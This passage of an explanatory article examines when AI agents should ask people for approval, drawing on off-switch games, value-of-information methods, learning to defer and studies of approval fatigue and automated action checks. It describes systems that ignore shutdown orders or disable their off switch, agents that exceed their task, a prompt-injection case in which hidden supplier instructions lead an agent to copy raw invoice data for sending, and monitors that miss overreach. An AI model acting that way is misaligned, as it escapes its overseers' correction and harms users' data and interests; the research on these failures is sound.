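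If cases arrive independently from a fixed distribution, average regret shrinks to zero as the run lengthens, but very slowly. For a million steps in one dimension, the main term in the upper bound on total regret is about 1.9 million if the constants are 1. An agent that never acted could lose at most a million, so the bound becomes informative only for much longer runs.

An email assistant that used this method would learn which messages to keep by deleting a few and seeing what happened. That may be acceptable for newsletters, but not for a lawsuit notice that falls inside the trusted region. The method also needs quick feedback, and the harm from deleting a legal notice may not become apparent for months.

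### A pessimist that defers to its mentor

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) takes a Bayesian approach that doesn't need to measure the distance between cases. Its agent starts with a possibly infinite list of models of how the world works and a prior, which is the probability it gives each model before seeing any evidence. It updates these probabilities as evidence arrives.

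To choose an action, the agent adds models in order of probability until their combined probability exceeds a threshold β, such as 95 per cent. It then picks the plan with the highest worst-case reward across those models. To decide whether to ask for help, it samples one model of the world and one of the mentor according to their current probabilities. It defers to the mentor if, under those two models, the mentor would do better than the agent's cautious plan by more than a random margin, or if every plan has a worst-case reward of zero.

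Cohen and Hutter prove that this agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor and that its probability of asking falls to zero. It can also surpass the mentor. For example, if the mentor tosses a coin to choose between an action worth 1 and an action worth 0.5, the agent learns to favour the better one.

Their main safety result concerns events that have never happened, such as the permanent deletion of a court notice. The probability that the agent ever causes such an event for the first time, without the mentor choosing the action, is at most

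(1 − β) / (c × w)

Here w is the prior probability of the true model of the world. The proof uses a second model that matches the true one until the event happens, after which every reward is zero. The number c is this second model's prior probability divided by w.

Until the event happens, both models make the same predictions, so no evidence can lower the second model's probability relative to the true one's. If β is high enough, the agent probably never stops considering the second model. In that case, any plan that would immediately cause the event has a worst case of zero, so the agent chooses another plan or asks the mentor. The designers don't need to describe the event or even think of it.

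This can require extreme pessimism. If w is 1 per cent, c is 10 per cent and β is 95 per cent, the formula gives an upper limit of 50, which guarantees nothing because a probability can't exceed 1. Limiting the probability to 1 per cent requires a β of 99.999 per cent. A long period in which the mentor makes all the decisions could give the agent evidence for the true model. If that raised w to 90 per cent, a β of 99.91 per cent would be enough.

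The proof requires both the true model and its disastrous counterpart to be on the agent's list from the start. Cohen and Hutter make this plausible by allowing very broad classes of models, but nobody can do the calculations for classes that broad. The results on performance and asking also describe only what happens eventually, with no limit on how long it takes. Plaut and colleagues used distances to avoid calculations over broad classes of models.

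Protection against all unprecedented events also covers harmless ones. An agent pessimistic enough to ask before deleting a lawsuit notice may also ask before deleting its first advert for garden furniture, since that is unprecedented too. It will ask less as it learns, but a user could lose patience before then.

### A mentor who is safe enough

The guarantees that involve a mentor mostly compare the agent with that mentor, so their strength depends on how safe the mentor is. A mentor with a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of causing disaster at each step has a 37 per cent chance of avoiding disaster for a million steps. If the risk per step is 1 in 10,000, that chance is practically zero, and any agent can match it. Plaut and colleagues say that if no mentor is almost always safe, it may be better not to use AI for the task.

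In the model, the mentor also has a fixed policy, always choosing the same action in the same case. A user who has always deleted delivery updates may need to keep them once a lawsuit begins. The assistant can treat this change as part of a fixed policy only if its description of each case includes whether there is a lawsuit.

### A measure of similarity that tracks what matters

Local generalization can hold without providing any protection. Suppose that keeping the lawsuit notice is perfectly safe, deleting it is certain disaster, and the closest message the user deleted is 0.1 away. The payoffs differ by 1 over that distance, so L must be at least 10. The limit on regret is proportional to L, so a limit of 0.01 when L is 1 becomes 0.1 when L is 10. If the closest deleted message is only 0.001 away, L must be at least 1,000 and the limit becomes 10, which is too large to offer any protection.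 If the assistant's features don't distinguish the two messages, local generalization fails for every value of L.

Plaut and colleagues give the example of spots on an X-ray. Spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm usually carry similar risks of cancer. If the risk jumped sharply at 3 mm, a measure of similarity based on size alone would mislead the agent, and a better one would place the two spots far apart. The agent doesn't need to know which features make up the measure, but it needs accurate distances. Plaut and colleagues compare this requirement to having a perfect novelty detector, which nobody has yet built.

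Safety is hard to guarantee without this assumption. The 2024 paper proves that if any departure from the mentor's action could be fatal, no algorithm that queries the mentor in a vanishing share of cases can guarantee safety, even when the mentor's policy belongs to a simple class.

### Time to wait for an answer

In these models, the mentor answers before anything else happens. In practice, an email user may be on a flight, and the human supervisor in a self-driving car may need several seconds to understand the situation. The agent then needs a fallback that is safe until the answer arrives.

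Leaving the lawsuit notice in the inbox is a good fallback as long as the assistant also stops deleting messages the notice might cover. The subscription renews at midnight, so waiting can cost the user money, and abstaining no longer has the guaranteed score of 0 that Liaw and Plaut assume. Designers can sometimes create a safe way to wait where none exists, for example by having a car keep enough distance to stop or by holding deleted mail for 30 days.

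## When is a question worth its cost?

The value of information is the expected gain from deciding after getting an answer instead of before. Decision theorists developed the idea in the 1960s. A question is worth asking if this gain is larger than the burden on the person who answers and no other option does better. When an assistant is unsure what a message means, its other options are to act on its best guess or do nothing.

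### Three options for one message

Suppose the email assistant is 90 per cent confident that the user would want the lawsuit notice deleted. A wrong permanent deletion does 100 points of harm, and a question takes 2 points of the user's time and patience. A right deletion gains 1 point by tidying the inbox, and leaving the message alone scores 0. The options are then worth

delete: 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 100 = −9.1

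ask: 0.9 × 1 − 2 = −1.1

do nothing: 0

If the assistant asks, it deletes the message only when the user wants it gone, so it avoids the loss of 100. But the answer gains it only 0.9 points over doing nothing, and asking loses 2 points. The assistant should leave the message where it is without asking.

The best option changes if a tidy inbox matters more to the user, or if the assistant moves the message to a recoverable bin.

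| Case | Delete | Ask | Do nothing | Value of information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right deletion gains 1, mistake loses 100 | −9.1 | −1.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Right deletion gains 5, mistake loses 100 | −5.5 | 2.5 | 0 | 4.5 |
| Right deletion gains 5, mistake loses 5 | 4.0 | 2.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

The assistant is 90 per cent confident in every row, so a fixed confidence threshold would produce the same response each time. Chow's rule accounts for the harm from a mistake, but when abstaining means asking, it considers only two options, asking and acting. In the first row, it would have the assistant ask a question that isn't worth the user's time.

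Let p be the assistant's confidence, v the gain from a right deletion, c the harm from a wrong one and k the burden of a question. Asking is better than doing nothing when p × v > k and, as in Chow's rule, deleting is better than asking when (1 − p) × c < k. In the second row, the assistant should leave the message alone below 40 per cent confidence, ask between 40 and 98 per cent, and delete above that. In the first row, the burden of a question is greater than the gain from a right deletion, so no level of confidence justifies asking. The assistant should delete if it is more than 99 per cent confident and otherwise do nothing.

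If one answer covers three such notices, the value of information in the first row rises to 2.7, and asking becomes the best option.

### Mistakes the user can undo

A recoverable bin makes acting the best option in the third row only if somebody finds the mistake. Suppose that rescuing the notice takes 1 point of effort and the loss is still 100 if nobody looks in the bin in time. For the average harm to be about 5, the user has to rescue the notice 96 per cent of the time. If they rescue it only 80 per cent of the time, the average harm is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 100 = 20.8, and deleting is worth about 2.4, slightly less than asking.

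A user who never saw the notice has no reason to search the bin for it. The assistant could make the user more likely to recover the notice by sending a short daily list of what it has binned, though reading the list also takes time.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) applies the same reasoning to when a robot has an incentive to let a person switch it off. In the paper's model, the robot is considering an action worth U to the person. The person knows U, but the robot has only a probability for each possible value.

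The robot can act at once, which is worth the average of U, or switch itself off, which is worth 0. It can also propose the action and wait. A rational person lets it go ahead if U is positive and switches it off if U is negative, so waiting is worth max(U, 0) in each case.

Whatever U turns out to be, max(U, 0) is at least as large as U and at least as large as 0. The same must hold for the averages:

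average of max(U, 0) ≥ the larger of (average of U) and 0

Deferring to the person therefore never lowers the expected value, and raises it whenever the robot gives some probability to the action being good and some to it being bad. The gain is the smaller of the expected benefit from the good cases and the expected harm from the bad ones. In the second row of the table, the expected benefit is 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 and the expected harm is 0.1 × 100 = 10, so the gain is 4.5, the same as the value of information.

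The result depends on the person switching the robot off for a reason. If the robot might instead be switched off at random, say by lightning, waiting never beats choosing the better of acting and stopping, because a random shutdown carries no information about U. The proof also assumes that waiting doesn't itself reduce utility and that the person doesn't make mistakes. A toddler in a self-driving car might press an off switch by mistake, so the car shouldn't offer one.

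Designers can strengthen a robot's incentive to defer by making it less certain of what people want. But Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot that is less certain than the evidence warrants is less useful to its user, and the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from.

### Where the incentive to defer disappears

The person may know what they want but lack a fact that the system has. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) gives the example of an assistant with file-deletion code that works on only one of two versions of the user's operating system. The assistant knows which version the code suits, and the user knows which version they have. If the assistant always waits for approval, the user's best policy is to refuse on the old version and approve on the new one. The user then blocks some code that would have worked and approves some that won't. The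 paper shows that in such a game it can be optimal for the assistant not to defer in some cases, even though the user is perfectly rational. In practice, an assistant can often avoid this problem by including what it knows in the question. "May I delete this notice, which tells you to keep messages about a lawsuit?" is much easier to answer well than "May I delete this message?"

A mistake in the system's own model of human values is harder to fix. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) examines the family of models that includes the off-switch game. In one of the paper's games, a system chooses between a safe option worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ. Only the human knows θ, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky option is worth either 2 or −50. In 10 per cent of games, a programming error flips a sign, and the system calculates that the risky option is worth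 2 + 52θ. That comes to either 2 or 54, both better than the safe option or being switched off. Nothing the human could reveal about θ would change the system's choice, so it ignores an order to shut down.

The error is disastrous only when θ is 1, which happens in 5 per cent of games. That loses 2.5 points on average, more than the 2 points the system could earn at best. When Carey hard-coded the system to obey a shutdown order, the human could again expect a positive result, 0.9 points with a simple policy. But this protection failed if the system could take a route where nobody could give the order.

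A system can also stop deferring because it has learned a lot. If the assistant's confidence in the second row rises from 90 to 99.9 per cent, the value of asking falls from 4.5 to 0.1, so it deletes the notice without asking. MIRI, Eliezer Yudkowsky's research organisation, calls this the problem of fully updated deference. A system that expects to learn enough later may even have a reason to avoid being switched off now. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' model, the robot can learn about U only from the person's decision. They acknowledge that a robot with another source of information might disable its switch, learn from that source and then decide for itself.

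This does no harm if what the system has learned is right, but it may become certain of something false because its starting assumptions left out the truth. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes an AI that plans to cover the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour but isn't quite sure which colour that is. It has a reason to ask which colour people prefer, but none to ask whether they want the paperclips. Neth (2025) adds in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* that an AI might not value learning, or might not be guaranteed to learn what people prefer.

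The value of information can still be useful for everyday decisions about when to ask, but these objections are a good reason to keep some protections outside the calculation. For example, an email assistant should obey "stop" whatever it has concluded about the user, and designers could require it to get permission for every permanent deletion.

### Letting a language model estimate the value

To apply the calculation to a real request, a system has to estimate what the user might want and how they would answer each question. In *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026), language models make these estimates. The model assigns a probability to each thing the user might want, considers several questions, predicts the answers and re-estimates the probabilities after each possible answer. It asks the question with the highest expected gain and stops when no question's expected gain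 exceeds a fixed penalty for asking.

The researchers tested this on a guessing game in which correctly identifying one of 100 animals earned 1 point and correctly diagnosing one of 15 diseases earned 10. If each question deducts 0.05 points, asking it is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than 5 percentage points for animals or 0.5 percentage points for diseases.

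In one pair of games, the value-based method stopped after eight questions about an animal, when it was 55 per cent confident in the right answer, an alpaca. A rule that asked until it was 90 per cent confident would have gone on to question 17. With a patient, the 90 per cent rule stopped after nine questions with a wrong diagnosis of irritable bowel syndrome. The value-based method asked four more questions and changed its diagnosis to constipation.

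The method did worse when asking a question carried a higher penalty. With Gemini 2.5 Flash and a penalty of 0.05, it scored 5.01 on the mixed games, compared with 3.65 for the best alternative, whose settings the researchers had tuned. At 0.10, it scored 1.38 and the best alternative scored 2.28. At 0.20, it scored −0.96, while never asking would have scored 0. It presumably overestimated what it would gain from an answer. Dong and colleagues also found that the models' probabilities were less well calibrated for diseases than for animals.

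### REVOIR and the value of a correction

People often correct an assistant without being asked. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, built this into a method called REVOIR, which compares two quantities:

value of acting = expected reward now + expected reward from trying again after a correction − burden of the correction

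value of asking = expected value of acting after the answer − burden of the question and answer

The system asks only if the value of asking is larger than the value of acting. If nobody can correct it, the value of acting is the expected immediate reward minus any burden of reading the result.

Suppose a user tells the email assistant to file some receipts, and the assistant is 60 per cent confident about which of two folders they mean. Filing the receipts correctly earns 10 points, asking a question subtracts 2 and needing a correction subtracts 3. If the user can't correct the assistant, acting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 and asking is worth 10 − 2 = 8, so it should ask. If the user can, acting is worth 6 + 0.4 × (10 − 3) = 8.8, so it should go ahead. A correction bothers the user more than a question does, but they have to make one only 40 per cent of the time.

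In the first of two tests, REVOIR answered ambiguous questions such as "Who played Santa in Miracle on 34th St?", which could mean the 1947 film or one of several remakes. A language model proposed five things the user might have meant and weighted each one. It then proposed five clarifying questions and simulated how the user would answer each question under each meaning. Another language model played the real user and scored the final answers from 0 to 1.

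The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, under one setting of the limits on how much the user should have to read and write. The information-gain method chooses the question with the largest expected reduction in uncertainty, while also accounting for the burden on the user. The threshold method keeps asking questions until its uncertainty falls below a set level.

| Method | Questions, no corrections possible | Score | Questions + corrections | Score |
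|---|---|---|---|---|
| REVOIR | 5.2 | 0.550 | 2.4 + 1.2 | 0.569 |
| Information gain | 8.2 | 0.529 | 7.8 + 1.5 | 0.556 |
| Uncertainty threshold | 3.9 | 0.522 | 9.9 + 2.0 | 0.541 |
| Standard reasoning agent | 3.8 | 0.541 | 4.5 + 0.6 | 0.568 |

The differences in score are small. Answering immediately scored 0.495, and an agent that had seen the right answer and put it in its own words scored 0.619. REVOIR's clearer advantage is that its burden on the user fell once corrections were possible, while every other method's rose. Under the tightest limits, however, REVOIR's total burden rose slightly, from 1.9 to 2.2, even though it asked only half as many questions.

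Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also tested whether models that reason for longer get better at deciding when to ask. They ran standard agents based on GPT-5.4-mini at five levels of reasoning effort. Above the "low" level, the agents asked very few questions, and their answers improved little and unevenly. Other reasoning models showed a similar trend. The researchers suggest that the models used the extra effort to compose a better answer rather than to check whether they had understood the question. That fits the earlier finding by Kirichenko and colleagues that training models to reason at length made them worse at abstaining.

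Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, by contrast, often listed the actors from several versions of the film when it had to answer without asking. With more than minimal reasoning, these answers scored higher than every method that asked questions. Covering every interpretation works well when the user only wants information, but not when they want the system to take an action, such as deleting a message.

The second test, ADAPT, simulates a household where an agent prepares meals for people with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk. With examples of other users to learn from, REVOIR satisfied 56 per cent of new users' preferences, about 6 percentage points more than an agent that always asked. A model that other researchers had trained specifically to ask good questions satisfied 44 per cent and asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR. Without the examples, REVOIR roughly matched the agent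 that always asked, using an eleventh as many questions.

All the users in these experiments were simulated. When people reviewed 89 of the question-answering conversations, they agreed with the simulated user in 72 of them about whether the final answer was satisfactory. But they accepted 10 of the 18 answers it had rejected, so real users might correct an assistant less often than the simulated users behind REVOIR's results.

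REVOIR omits the option of doing nothing. Its reward for completing a task is never negative, so even a bad attempt scores at least zero before counting the burden on the user. An email assistant would need to include the loss of 100 for a wrong permanent deletion and compare both values with the value of leaving the message alone.

It also evaluates each question on its own. Suppose the assistant can safely archive some files only if it knows both which lawsuit they concern and whether the case is over. Neither answer alone would change what it does, so each question seems worthless, even though asking both could be valuable.

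### Why information gain can pick the wrong question

Information gain measures how much an answer is expected to reduce uncertainty, whatever that uncertainty is about. Suppose the user tells the assistant to clear out last week's automated messages. The assistant thinks the user's week is equally likely to start on Sunday or Monday. The only message from that Sunday is a shop newsletter that the user would be happy to lose either way. The assistant is also 90 per cent confident that the user wants the lawsuit notice deleted.

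Uncertainty between two equally likely possibilities is 1 bit. For probabilities of 90 and 10 per cent, it is

−0.9 × log₂(0.9) − 0.1 × log₂(0.1) ≈ 0.47 bits

An assistant that maximises information gain therefore asks which day the week starts on. This question has no value, because the assistant would delete the newsletter whatever the answer is. Asking about the notice removes less than half as much uncertainty but gains 4.5 points, based on the figures in the second row of the first table.

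Nguyen-Hien and colleagues show that information gain is a special case of the value of information, in which the only reward is for being certain of the user's intent. Information gain is a good guide when all the uncertainty matters about equally to the task. That may be why Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) got useful results from it in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*. They trained a small model to ask questions whose answers made the user's true goal more probable. The goal descriptions came from the tasks, so they probably contained few irrelevant details. With five agents, the trained questioner raised the success rate by 3.7 per cent and added only 0.3 steps per task on average.

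### Asking before the work depends on the answer

The same answer can lose value as a task goes on. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) removed information from the instructions for 84 tasks and supplied it at different points while an agent worked. The study measured how often at least one of three attempts succeeded. The table covers missing information about the goal (what the user wants produced) and the input (which data to use). MCP-Atlas tests the use of software tools, and SWE-Bench Pro tests code repair.

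| Missing information | Never supplied | After 10% of the work | After 50% | After 90% | Supplied at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, MCP-Atlas | 40% | 78% | 44% | 39% | 80% |
| Input, MCP-Atlas | 33% | 46% | 36% | 25% | 57% |
| Goal, SWE-Bench Pro | 46% | 86% | 67% | 71% | 83% |
| Input, SWE-Bench Pro | 63% | 100% | 79% | 75% | 83% |

On MCP-Atlas, learning the goal early was almost as good as knowing it from the start, but most of the benefit was gone by the middle of the task. In code repair, even late information was clearly better than none. These results contradict the claim in the paper's summary that supplying any kind of information after the midpoint is worse than never supplying it. Each row covers only 18 to 28 combinations of model and task, so small differences mean little. In a third group of tasks, set in a simulated company, agents succeeded too rarely for timing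 to make a clear difference.

Gulati and colleagues explain the decline with a simple limit:

value of an answer now ≤ value at the start × (1 − share of the work already committed)

Suppose an assistant asks which messages a lawsuit covers, and the answer is worth 50 points if it comes before the assistant starts tidying. If the assistant has already permanently deleted 60 per cent of the messages the answer affects, the answer is worth at most 20 points. If those messages are in a recoverable bin, the assistant can restore them, and the answer keeps most of its value.

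The agents in the study tended to ask too late. When three models from late 2025 could choose when to ask, GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43 per cent of the way through a task on average, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked halfway through. Gemini 3 Flash never asked. An assistant can reasonably delay asking about a fact it may find by itself, such as the name of a lawsuit, but it should ask what the user wants before it deletes anything.

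### When waiting does harm

Doing nothing has scored 0 so far, but it can be the worst option when there is a deadline. Take the subscription that renews at midnight, which the user is equally likely to want to keep or cancel. Suppose an unwanted renewal loses them 40 points because the company gives no refunds, and an unwanted cancellation loses 10 because they have to sign up again. Doing nothing is then worth −0.5 × 40 = −20, and cancelling −0.5 × 10 = −5. Asking is worth −2 if the user answers in time.

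If there is only a 60 per cent chance of an answer before midnight, the value of asking depends on what the assistant does if it hears nothing. If it then cancels just before midnight, the expected value of asking is −2 − 0.4 × 5 = −4, which is better than cancelling at once. If it lets the subscription renew, the expected value is −2 − 0.4 × 20 = −10, which is worse than cancelling at once.

Some delays do harm gradually. Suppose colleagues are waiting for the user to confirm a meeting, and each hour without a reply does half a point of harm. The assistant is 90 per cent confident that the user wants to accept. A wrong acceptance would do 30 points of harm, so accepting without asking does 3 points on average. If the user is at their desk, asking does only 2 points of harm, so the assistant should ask. If they are on a six-hour flight, waiting for the answer adds another 3 points, for a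 total of 5, so the assistant should accept the meeting and tell them when they land.

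## How much is the human's answer worth?

Most of the calculations so far assume that the user answers correctly. Real users misread questions, approve requests without reading them and sometimes have less information than the system. Asking is then worth less than the calculated value of information, and can even make the decision worse.

### Learning to defer

Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, proposed that a system deciding whether to hand a case to a person should take that person's mistakes into account. They called this learning to defer. Their example is a program that screens for melanoma and is bad at recognising a type without pigment. Under Chow's rule, it should pass such cases to a doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at recognising them, the program should make the diagnosis itself, despite its low confidence. Chow's reject option is the special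 case in which handing over always carries the same expected loss.

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, give the best rule when all mistakes count equally and asking is free. The system should hand over a case if

P(the person is right) ≥ P(the system's best answer is right)

If asking is a burden, the person must be enough more likely than the system to be right to justify it. Suppose a wrong decision does 10 points of harm and asking a question does 2. The email assistant is 75 per cent confident about which folder some receipts belong in, and also 75 per cent confident that a message claiming to be from a court is genuine. The user is almost always right about folders but is easily fooled by forgeries.

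| Decision | Assistant right | User right | Expected loss from acting | Expected loss from asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which folder? | 75% | 99% | 2.5 | 2 + 0.1 = 2.1 |
| Is the message genuine? | 75% | 65% | 2.5 | 2 + 3.5 = 5.5 |

Chow's rule requires 80 per cent confidence here, so the assistant would ask both questions. Under learning to defer, it would ask only about the folder. People usually know best what they want, but they can be poor judges of whether a message is forged or what a command will do, and many requests for permission depend on both kinds of judgment.

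Mozannar and Sontag also recommend training the system with the person's strengths in mind. In one of their examples, the cases fall into two groups, and the classifier can draw only one straight boundary. Trained alone, it does badly on both groups, but trained alongside an expert who handles the larger group perfectly, it can specialise in the smaller one. This training requires examples of the expert's decisions together with the right answers. That is a problem for intent inference, because the right answer usually comes from the same user whose reliability is in doubt.

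Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents*, apply a similar idea to agents. They define the value of support as the probability that help would materially improve what the agent would have done alone. They prove that an agent can keep the rate of missed opportunities for help below a chosen level, with the fewest possible requests, by asking whenever this probability passes a threshold. Since an agent can't tell whether help would have mattered unless it asks, their algorithm also has it ask about a small random share of the cases it would otherwise handle alone. If that share is 5 per cent, each missed opportunity found this way counts as 20. On four kinds of task, Gemini 2.5 Flash asked for help far less often with this method than when it decided for itself, and missed at most slightly more opportunities.

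Kiyani and colleagues suggest counting any changed answer as an improvement when the helper is reliable. This could backfire with a tired user who approves everything, because no answer would ever change and the system would learn to treat its questions as unnecessary.

### How carefully people check

In manual mode, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks the user to approve commands and file changes. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97 per cent of these prompts but reject 39 per cent of the plans it presents. Most of the commands are probably safe, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless.

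Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 paid testers through a research firm. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. An automated check, in which another model reviews each action, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent. The testers caught only six that the check missed, so using both would have stopped 943.

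Anthropic was evaluating its own product and used the results to justify making the automated check the default. The testers also had nothing of their own at stake in the test environment, which may have made them less careful. The study concerned dangerous commands, which hardly anyone would want to run, so it doesn't show how well people answer questions about their own unclear wishes.

The figures still matter for deciding whether to ask. Suppose an action has a 10 per cent chance of an error that does 100 points of harm, as with permanently deleting the lawsuit notice, and asking about it imposes a burden of 2 points. A reviewer who catches every error prevents 10 points of harm on average, so the question is clearly worthwhile. A reviewer who catches 13.6 per cent of errors prevents only 1.36 points, which is less than the burden. After 50 prompts, the harm prevented falls to 0.5 points.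 The reviewer has to catch at least 20 per cent of errors for the harm prevented to match the burden of asking.

Acting without asking is still unsafe. Deleting the notice does 10 points of harm on average, and asking such a reviewer first brings the total to 10.64. If the answer is worth so little, the assistant should leave the message where it is.

Independent studies also find that people approve requests without much thought. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) surveyed software practitioners and found that, of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 33.6 per cent had become less careful over time and 20.6 per cent approved requests by default. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers and found that careful habits in reviewing code didn't reliably carry over to approving actions. Among developers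 who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 61 per cent often approved at least one type of action without a close look, compared with 67 per cent of the others. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems involving agents were more likely to approve actions this way than developers who didn't.

These are self-reports, and people may not notice their own lapses. In a small study of 12 people, *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) found that users could describe paying less attention but might not notice it at the time. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) instead examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. User review contributed to 105 of them, including 80 in which actions were approved automatically.

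People do much better in some experiments. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. Participants who decided on every action blocked about 60 per cent of those seven. But the session was short, the descriptions were in plain language, and more than a third of the prompts contained something to catch. An email user might see one serious mistake in a thousand requests, so their catch rate may be closer to Anthropic's figure.

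Developers could measure how much their own users' answers are worth. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests planting known errors to see whether the overseer catches them. The email assistant could occasionally propose deleting a message that the user has marked as important, and keep the message whatever the user replies. Users should know about such tests in advance, or they may stop trusting the assistant.

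### Questions people can answer

An agent's request for approval can look harmless because it leaves out what happened earlier. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals of some invoices. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice data into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and the file name look fine, so a user who sees only the request has no reason to refuse.

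In a test with 80 volunteers, 20 saw each of four kinds of prompt. The best one quoted the user's original instruction, showed the exact action, stated its combined consequence in plain words and linked each claim to the evidence. It didn't include a judgment on whether the action broke the user's instruction. A chronological log contained the same facts, but the user had to connect them.

The last column is a rough estimate of what each prompt would be worth in the example above if a right action gains 5 points. It assumes that the burden on the user is proportional to the time they take, with the shortest prompt set at 2 points.

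| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests rejected | Median time | Estimated net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 8.3% | 16 s | 2.1 |
| Exact action | 43.3% | 10.0% | 23 s | 2.3 |
| Full log | 32.5% | 12.5% | 39 s | 1.5 |
| Combined consequence | 24.2% | 14.2% | 33 s | 2.9 |

Most of the improvement in safety came from giving people more information. But on these assumptions the full log is worth less than a short description, because it takes so long to read. The advantage of stating the consequence over giving the log is uncertain, since the study was small and its adjusted estimate is compatible with no difference. Half of the requests were unsafe, so all four prompts would probably do worse in ordinary use. For violations that depended on several earlier steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests whether they were given the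 log or the stated consequence.

An email assistant can apply the same principles by telling the user what the lawsuit notice requires and then asking, "Should I delete it, keep it, or keep it and stop deleting messages it might cover?" The third option matters because a user who only says "no" may save the notice but still lose the evidence. Salerno and colleagues similarly recommend that agents distinguish a refusal of one action from a refusal of the whole approach, and show whether the user can undo an action.

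Timing may help explain why Claude Code's users reject so many plans and so few commands. Users see a plan while changing course is still easy, whereas a single command arrives in the middle of the work. Gulati and colleagues likewise found that an answer about the goal is worth most before the work depends on it. Plans may also contain more to object to. Still, 57 per cent of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey wanted agents to pause when instructions were ambiguous.

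Asking fewer questions should preserve the user's attention, but only if the assistant drops the right ones. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) simulated payment agents and users who became more likely to approve with every prompt. When the agent asked only about amounts and new payees, attacks succeeded in 31 per cent of sessions. Actions that no longer triggered a prompt accounted for 25 of those 31 percentage points. The simulation assumed the users' fatigue, so the exact figures mean little. An email assistant that stopped asking about automated mail to spare its user would also handle the lawsuit notice without asking.

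### Answers that the question creates

People sometimes construct a preference when asked for it, so how a system asks can affect both the answer and the effort of giving it. Yan's study compared three ways of handling permission. One group decided on every action. For a second group, a model approved some actions and referred the rest to them. A third group first set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories, such as spending money or deleting something. The prompts described each action in the same words for all three groups.

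The first group approved 40 per cent of the requests that went beyond the task, the second 46 per cent and the third 67 per cent. For requests to read the user's private messages, the figures were 35, 43 and 74 per cent. The third group saw a prompt only if they had chosen "ask", which removed some of the people most likely to refuse. But even if every action that a "never" rule blocked counts as a refusal, 60 per cent of the third group's actions went ahead.

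Yan can't say why. People who had set rules may have assumed that anything that reached them was probably acceptable. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which looks cautious but only postpones the decision. They also felt about as much in control as the other groups did, so a user's sense of control is poor evidence that their answers protect them.

A user shown photo "memories" of a former partner could easily answer "Shall I clear out these old photos?" differently from "Shall I permanently delete these pictures of the two of you?" If the assistant suspects that its wording is determining the answer, it can describe the options neutrally and choose one that the user can reverse. Asking again in different words would show whether the answer is stable, though few users would put up with that for every message.

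### Whether one "yes" covers the next case

An assistant that learns from approvals has to decide how much evidence each one provides. Suppose users approve 97 per cent of acceptable requests and 86.4 per cent of harmful ones, roughly as in Anthropic's data. If the assistant is 90 per cent confident that the user wanted the notice deleted, a "yes" multiplies the odds of 9 to 1 by 0.97/0.864. That raises its confidence to only 91 per cent, below the 98 per cent that Chow's rule required for deleting the notice. A "no" is much stronger evidence and lowers its confidence to about 66 per cent.

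Repeated approvals don't solve this, because the same tired user produced all of them. Salerno and colleagues warn against treating such approvals as stable preferences. An assistant that counted each "yes" as new evidence could soon become almost certain about something the user had never considered.

A user's approval of one action, even if carefully considered, may not cover the next. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes testing an automated check on 52 real agent actions that went beyond what the user wanted. The check missed 17 per cent of them. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, a user's request to clean up some proposed code changes did not give the agent permission to overwrite the project's history.

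An approval is a sound precedent only if the reason for it also applies to the new case. If the user agrees to delete a notice about a lawsuit that has ended, the assistant shouldn't delete one about a lawsuit that has just begun. Yan suggests a system could detect a pattern in past approvals and propose a narrow rule for the user to confirm, such as allowing messages to one recipient. The user then decides what the permission covers, so the assistant doesn't have to guess.

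### Whether automated checks can replace approval

The case for replacing routine approval is strong if the user approves almost everything. In the example above, a check that catches 89 per cent of errors saves 8.9 points without interrupting anyone. Anthropic reports that its check wrongly blocked only 0.4 per cent of 10,000 actions from its employees' ordinary work. When the check blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer method. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the agent goes back to asking the user.

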